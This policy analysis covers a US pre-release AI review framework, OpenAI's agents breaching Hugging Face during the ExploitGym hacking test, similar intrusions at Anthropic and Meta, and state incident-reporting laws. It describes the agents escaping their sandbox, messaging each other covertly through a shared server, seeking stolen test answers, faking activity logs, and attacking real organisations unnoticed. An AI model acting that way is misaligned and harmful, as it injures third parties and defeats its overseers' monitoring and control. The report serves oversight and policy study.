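The framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. People can use a closed-source model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, only through its developer's service. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", whereas the order tied coverage to a measured level of hacking ability. The vaguer wording might let officials include a model because of biological risks, but it also makes coverage harder for developers to predict.

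The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order made no such exception. Review before release may well matter most for open models, because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cannot recall files that people have already copied. Nolan pointed out that the exclusion also covers the releases that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But Chinese developers were never likely to join a voluntary American review, and CAISI can test their models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.

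American companies that publish open models avoid a possible 30-day delay, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Others were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a major change. But the order requires protection against "insider risk" when a company hands a model to the government, so the rule might instead apply to government employees. This reading fits the logs and secure storage better. If it is correct, the framework does not limit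 internal deployment.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This saves testers from examining a model that will change before release, but the government then sees a model only after the developer has probably been using it for some time. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, less than a month before the meeting, involved an unreleased model.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a rule could explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, but there is no public evidence that it exists.

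### Which models have gone through it

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework was not yet finished, so Google must have used some earlier arrangement.

GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate for the new review, because OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical". OpenAI began a phased release on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list outside evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour. It is unconfirmed whether Astra also went through the federal review. There would have been time for it, since OpenAI announced its concerns about the model on 7 August, 27 days before release, but the company may have spent those weeks on its own safeguards.

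Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 two days earlier, at first only to vetted American organisations, which is closer to the order's design. But it may have done so only to keep the promise of early access it made to the government on 30 June, before the framework existed.

### Whether it amounts to licensing

Critics on both the left and the right object that the review is really a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress, on the left, has made the fullest case. It argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, although no single step created one: the government forced Anthropic's models off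 the market, asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit a launch, and then cleared that launch.

The think tank also calls the controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order's clause against licensing. This overstates what the clause says, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under export law. The clause therefore gives a developer less protection than it first appears to, since officials can rule out a licence in one document and impose controls under another power the next week.

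A writer for Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the president could not have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to create one by order alone. But a court can act only if a company sues, and OpenAI chose to comply.

In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI behaved like a company waiting for a licence. It had planned an open launch, postponed it because officials asked, and went ahead once they were satisfied. If Altman's message to staff was accurate, it also needed approval for each early customer. But none of the accounts describes a penalty or a threat from officials, and OpenAI's own statement called the preview a response to a request.

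The Center for American Progress sees the threat as implicit, since OpenAI had just watched the government take Fable 5 offline. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI had other reasons to agree. The delay was likely to be short, and with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than it would have a month earlier. It may also have shared some of the officials' concerns.

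The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that officials could hold back a model without using any legal power. Because the model came out before the framework was finished, the case is weaker evidence of how officials have treated models since August. The framework might have given them firmer control, or it might have tied them to a fixed procedure and a deadline. Axios' phrase "green light" is a reporter's description and does not settle either question, although the Center for American Progress treats it as making government approval a formal practice.

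The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that a compulsory system would need a government benchmark for determining when a model has become dangerous, and that section 3 of the order creates one even though it rejects compulsion. The center considered this a sturdier foundation than Biden's order.

### What the secrecy protects

Critics find it easier to show that companies cannot know the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies have read it. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for the rules to be published (Stan (2026),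 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

Under the order, an uninvited developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it won't learn the rule used to decide. The invited companies may not know the rule much better, since officials reportedly left the main terms undefined. They do know the procedure, including when to hand over a model, how the government will store it and which officials will examine it. A start-up planning a release could lose weeks if it learns the procedure late.

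The administration has said little to justify keeping the framework private. Forlini could not establish whether it did so for national security, because it did not want outside advice, or for some other reason. The best argument for secrecy is that developers who knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. This is presumably why the order classifies the benchmarking process.

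In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) agrees that governments can reasonably review such models before release and classify some technical details. But she points out that US export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. For example, a company selling encryption software could look up the key length at which controls applied, but the government's methods for assessing the software were classified. She suggests that officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without publishing the tests.

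Her comparison is persuasive for thresholds and even more so for the rest of the framework. The order does not require officials to publish the framework, as Axios noted, but it does not classify it either. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the maximum length of a review, the procedure for an appeal or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. De Mooy wrote in early August that about 100 organisations had been approved for access under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to detect while the criteria and the list of approved organisations are secret.

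A second possible defence of informal review is speed. Officials wrote the framework in 60 days, whereas Biden's Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule. They also cleared GPT-5.6 in 13 days, less than the 30 that the order allows for a different stage. A company may prefer an informal review this quick to a formal one that takes months, but OpenAI had no guarantee that its review would be quick. De Mooy proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the time limit for review expires, unless officials name a law that lets them stop the release and explain their reasons in writing.

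The last defence of the review is that the order's text lets any developer decline. But this weakens the case for the review as a source of information. The Congressional Research Service warned that the government would have gaps in its knowledge if major developers stayed out. Officials can close those gaps by penalising refusal, but the review is then no longer voluntary in practice. The only well-documented refusal, Anthropic's over Fable 5, came before the framework existed and ended in export controls. De Mooy suggests a milder incentive, which is to let companies advertise that a model has completed the review. That would attract large developers, but it would also add to the worries of the open-model companies, which the framework leaves out.

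Members of Congress are in much the same position as the public. Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer asking for details of the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". De Mooy asks for less than Trahan does. She wants unclassified figures each year on how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how many developers have used the review or whether any has turned it down.

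## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face: how the authorities found out

Officials who review a model before release rely on its developer to know what the model has done. In July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

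### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI was running two models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The models worked as agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access and with some safeguards off. They could reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for each other and later to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them.

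In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described three occasions on which its staff had noticed something earlier:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool picked up agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
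- **5 July.** The server had crashed the night before, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents got back on the internet the next day through a different flaw. According to OpenAI, the managers in charge of incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. They had repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour.

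On 5 July, OpenAI was also waiting for the government to agree to a general release of GPT-5.6, which went ahead four days later. There is no public sign that OpenAI told the officials involved about the compromised server. It may have regarded the problem as an ordinary security fault.

### The break-in and the notice of 16 July

The break-in lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of its code.

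Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the AI system the company uses to sort its security alerts flagged the attack. Staff then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attacker's commands. They concluded that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but they could not tell which model it used or who was running it. The disclosure also says that the company had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies".

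The notice says only that Hugging Face detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it noticed the attack almost immediately. The weekend may have slowed its response, since the improvements it announced included getting serious alerts to a person within minutes on any day of the week.

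The table shows who knew what that month. The entries for OpenAI follow its technical report.

| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face and law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Did not know that agents had escaped again | Hugging Face detected an intruder and shut it out |
| 16 | Had not connected the attack with its own tests | Law enforcement had a report of an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
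| 17 | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face still did not know whose agent it was |
| 19 | Received an alert and found agents attacking its own internal systems | As before |
| 20 | Found evidence that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face | Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's part |
| 21 | Published its first statement | Anyone could read who was responsible |

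In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned new attacks on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI connected the two the next day, when it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those passwords and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

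Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, later said at the Black Hat security conference that staff only realised the models had escaped a second time when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

### Whether the FBI called OpenAI

In a Reuters report carried by CTech, *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a person familiar with the matter said that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI. Reuters also reported that OpenAI staff had spotted clues in their logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, but Reuters could not establish what had prompted them to look. OpenAI's technical report later attributed the discovery to an automatic alert on 19 July. Some online retellings say that OpenAI found out because the FBI called it on 18 or 19 July,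 but the news reports do not support this, and the technical report's account of the response does not mention such a call.

Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the FBI declined to comment. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. One may be the date of first contact. Reuters' sources said OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate about the attack until around 20 July, but OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. Both accounts could be right if the sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own role.

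The best-supported account is therefore that the FBI learned of a break-in from Hugging Face. There is no evidence that the FBI knew whose models were responsible before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after OpenAI's announcement that the agent's sophistication had made his company suspect a frontier lab (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

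Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asked whether OpenAI deserved credit for reporting the incident or had confessed because law enforcement was already investigating. The timing does not settle this. OpenAI published its statement quickly, a day after making the connection. But by then Hugging Face also knew and had already gone to the authorities, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter secret for long.

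### What a duty to report could have changed

A developer can report only what it knows. OpenAI first had evidence of its role on 20 July, at least four days after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach as soon as it discovered it, officials would still have heard about the attack from the victim first. (A California official later said that the breach fell below the threshold for reporting under state law.)

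But OpenAI knew about the earlier escapes. A law that covered agents breaking out of a test environment could have led to a report in late May, in late June or on 5 July, six days before the break-in. Officials could then have asked what the agents had been doing on the server and whether it was safe to restart the tests.

They might not have learned much from such a report, since OpenAI's own managers had missed the importance of the message board. The law would also need a sensible threshold for reporting, because models often break small rules during tests, and an office that received a report of each case would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

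Better monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI says that its current system for reading models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which produce too much data for employees to watch in real time. A requirement to monitor tests automatically, and to stop them when nobody answers an alert, could have exposed the escape in time to prevent the break-in. OpenAI says it is now building a system to stop tests in this way.

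### What Anthropic and Meta found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for tests in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found the three intrusions it disclosed on 30 July (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest intrusion dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the victims told Anthropic they had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

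These cases are a harder problem for governments than the Hugging Face breach because neither the developer nor the two victims who replied had noticed the intrusions, so they could not have alerted the authorities. Spot checks would not have helped much either. If each intrusion took place in a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three. But Anthropic found them within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, once it knew what to look for.

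The models did real but limited harm. In one case, a model broke into a company that had the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. In another, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and the software stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. These details come from *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public. According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and showed no sign of trying to cheat. Only the latest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic thought that even this model had gone too far before stopping.

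Irregular, a security firm, was the outside evaluator whose error had let the models onto the internet. Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real company with the same website name as an invented target. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the same mistake by Irregular led to Meta's case and all three of Anthropic's.

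A contractor that works for several developers may be better placed than any of them to notice such a pattern, but a reporting duty that applies only to developers would not cover the contractor. Irregular also took part in Anthropic's review, so it helped investigate the effects of its own error. Its knowledge of the test environment was useful, but its involvement made the review less independent. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards for safe testing. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests after the disclosure.

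### What outside investigators added

OpenAI released its account in stages. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement, according to Fortune (2026). In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI described the message board at Black Hat on 5 August and published its full technical report three weeks later.

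On the same day as that report, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Three investigators had worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted (summary in Pacifici (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

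The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security failed or how well it responded. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, and only 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026). Either way, it left out the warning signs in May. The public account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

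People outside the company found more. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki in May. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published its report (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). Independent investigators then found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent malformed files to its servers weeks before the main attack (The News International, *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach*, 2026). OpenAI had reported in August that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but said there was no evidence of a link to the July breach.

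On 24 September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) covered research by Transluce that linked OpenAI's agents to undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. The research also suggested that the agents might have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month. This last finding is the least certain but potentially the most serious, because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face breach in July.

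### What officials learned from OpenAI

Little is publicly known about what OpenAI told federal officials in private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That week, OpenAI said publicly that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report supports this but adds that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had been involved in the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two models differed in their later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, but officials considering Astra's release would still have had reason to ask about the connection. It is unclear whether they knew of it in July.

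Other officials had to ask for information after the event. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general also announced an investigation. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Mission Local reported that month that members of Congress had so far had little success getting key records from the company.

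## State laws that require incident reports, and the federal proposals

California's SB 53, the first frontier AI law in the United States, had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports, told legislators that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, and Congress has not passed a reporting law.

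### Who must report, and what

The duty applies to "frontier developers", which the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in President Biden's order. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The law also covers research models that never leave the company, because the model does not have to be on sale.

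A frontier developer must report any of the following "critical safety incidents":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

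A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

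These definitions leave out some events that a security agency would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it had led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further amendments. The part of the law that protects employees who report dangers keeps a slightly wider definition of an incident, which includes a theft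 of model weights that damages property.

### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases.

A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could cover all this in four sentences. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI kept adding to its account for more than a month.

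Arnold and Llerena, who analysed the law for the research institute LawAI, listed questions officials would need answered about a breach like that one, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, whether anything similar had happened before and when the company planned to restart its tests. An answer about earlier incidents would have revealed the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. SB 53 does not require a developer to answer any of these questions in its report. Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to have the power to investigate.

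Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. This requirement is the only part of SB 53 that gives officials regular information about unreleased models when nothing has gone wrong.

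Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law allows the office and the state attorney general to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but it doesn't give them permission to share the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

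The public cannot obtain any of these documents, since the law exempts them from California's public records act. The legislature said it exempted them because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called the penalties relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act, according to Fortune (2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

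### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, so New York's finance officials may hear of an incident sooner than California's.

Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York and Illinois laws as stricter than California's and reports that OpenAI has backed both.

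The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard among the three states wherever they operate. If so, New York's 72-hour deadline could become the norm. Because all three states define a reportable incident the same way, a shorter deadline gets reports to officials sooner without making more incidents reportable.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach counted

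The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was not one of the three kinds of incident that depend on harm. It was close to what the law calls a catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded OpenAI's control, but it was far too small to qualify.

The remaining part of the definition is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena analyzed it in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. An incident has to meet every element, and each one is open to dispute.

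The first requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might have used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside the company knew then whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

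The law also requires that the deception served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, and it is a stretch to call that deception. Faking a log fits the wording better, because a false log misleads whoever is monitoring the agents. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the faked entries did not enable the escape, but the law does not clearly require that they did, since it mentions monitoring separately from controls.

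The law's exception for testing is narrower than press accounts suggest. It applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the duty as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, was designed to find out whether models could exploit software flaws in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. They considered the incident arguably outside the exception, and the law's wording supports them.

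The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was a long way from the mass injury or destruction that the law has in mind, and noted that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions. But there is a reasonable case that the breach met this element, which concerns risk and does not require harm. About 700 agents had joined an attack on a real company's live systems, using previously unknown flaws, while OpenAI was unaware that they had escaped. That is at least some evidence that a much more damaging attack could happen. The law gives no test for whether an increase is "material", so this is a matter of judgement.

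Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

Snow's view matters because his office receives the reports, but it does not settle the law. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a court would have to decide it. In its account of the hearing, Mission Local did not explain which element Snow thought was missing. He also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their finding about the logs, so he may have had less evidence of deception than the public has now. On the present evidence, a duty to report is still best described as "arguable," as Arnold and Llerena put it, though the case for one is somewhat stronger than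 it was in July.

The order of events also illustrates their main complaint, that a developer may need a full investigation to discover whether it had to file a report. OpenAI found evidence of its role on 20 July. If the 15 days started then, a report was due on 4 August, three weeks before the outside investigators published their findings. OpenAI could argue that the 15 days start only when it discovers that an incident qualifies, which would let a slow investigation postpone the deadline.

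OpenAI did communicate with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, a spokesperson told Bloomberg in comments relayed by KQED. The company may have told them more than SB 53 would have required, but the public has no way to check.

### What California has received so far

The number of incident reports developers have filed is not publicly known. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports, but gives no figures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

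If developers filed no reports, they would not necessarily be breaking the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions over the summer, but none is known to have injured anyone, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover them.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report may contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to prevent readers from guessing which company is involved.

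Also by 1 January, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. When Mission Local asked about the gap, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the department's review covers only the three terms that determine which companies the law applies to: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach, so legislators would have to take that up themselves.

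### OpenAI's request and what the legislature did

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

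OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The proposed definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and it does not require injuries, deception or a billion dollars of damage. It is still fairly narrow. The attack of 19 July on OpenAI's own systems had no third-party victim, and when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May, they may not have compromised anything confidential. The definition might also exclude the events that led up to the breach, when agents left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission, although the word "could" leaves room for argument.

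Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request. He thought it helped for OpenAI to say that a model can be dangerous before release, because the idea is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company behaved during the debate over the bill.

The request came ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August. Legislators did pass two bills on AI auditing, which Newsom signed on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state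 with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia.

Neither bill widened the duty to report incidents. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed getting "sufficient information on serious incidents" to the government among California's remaining tasks.

In the meantime, Newsom used his own authority to order state agencies on 18 September to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

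### What federal law could change

OpenAI describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. He expects a chance to pass one in early 2027, when a new Congress begins. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, has called instead for a federal AI safety institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

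Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, so the effect on state reporting duties is uncertain. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need good evidence quickly to do that, and the developer would hold most of it.

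The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that it would slow development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting requirement, officials would go back to relying on voluntary disclosure.

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require a report to the state. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard and then doesn't, it violates California law, so a federal guidance document with no penalties of its own could become enforceable in California.

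Under this arrangement, a developer would avoid duplicate reports, but Cal OES could lose information it now has a right to receive. Executive Order 14409 does not look like a suitable substitute because it sets no duty to report incidents, and its voluntary review concerns a model's hacking ability before release.

SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for models that companies supply to the military or intelligence agencies, because the terms of those contracts may be secret.

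### The argument over a lower threshold

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. Their examples are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt. They would keep the current narrow categories for more demanding disclosures and let regulators adjust the rules as some kinds of incident become familiar.

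This would create far more reports to read. Cal OES has a point that an emergency office should not receive a report of every security problem at an AI company, but it can handle more reports if most are brief and only a few need urgent attention. Expertise is the harder problem, and Arnold and Llerena accept that governments would need more staff and some help from outside auditors.

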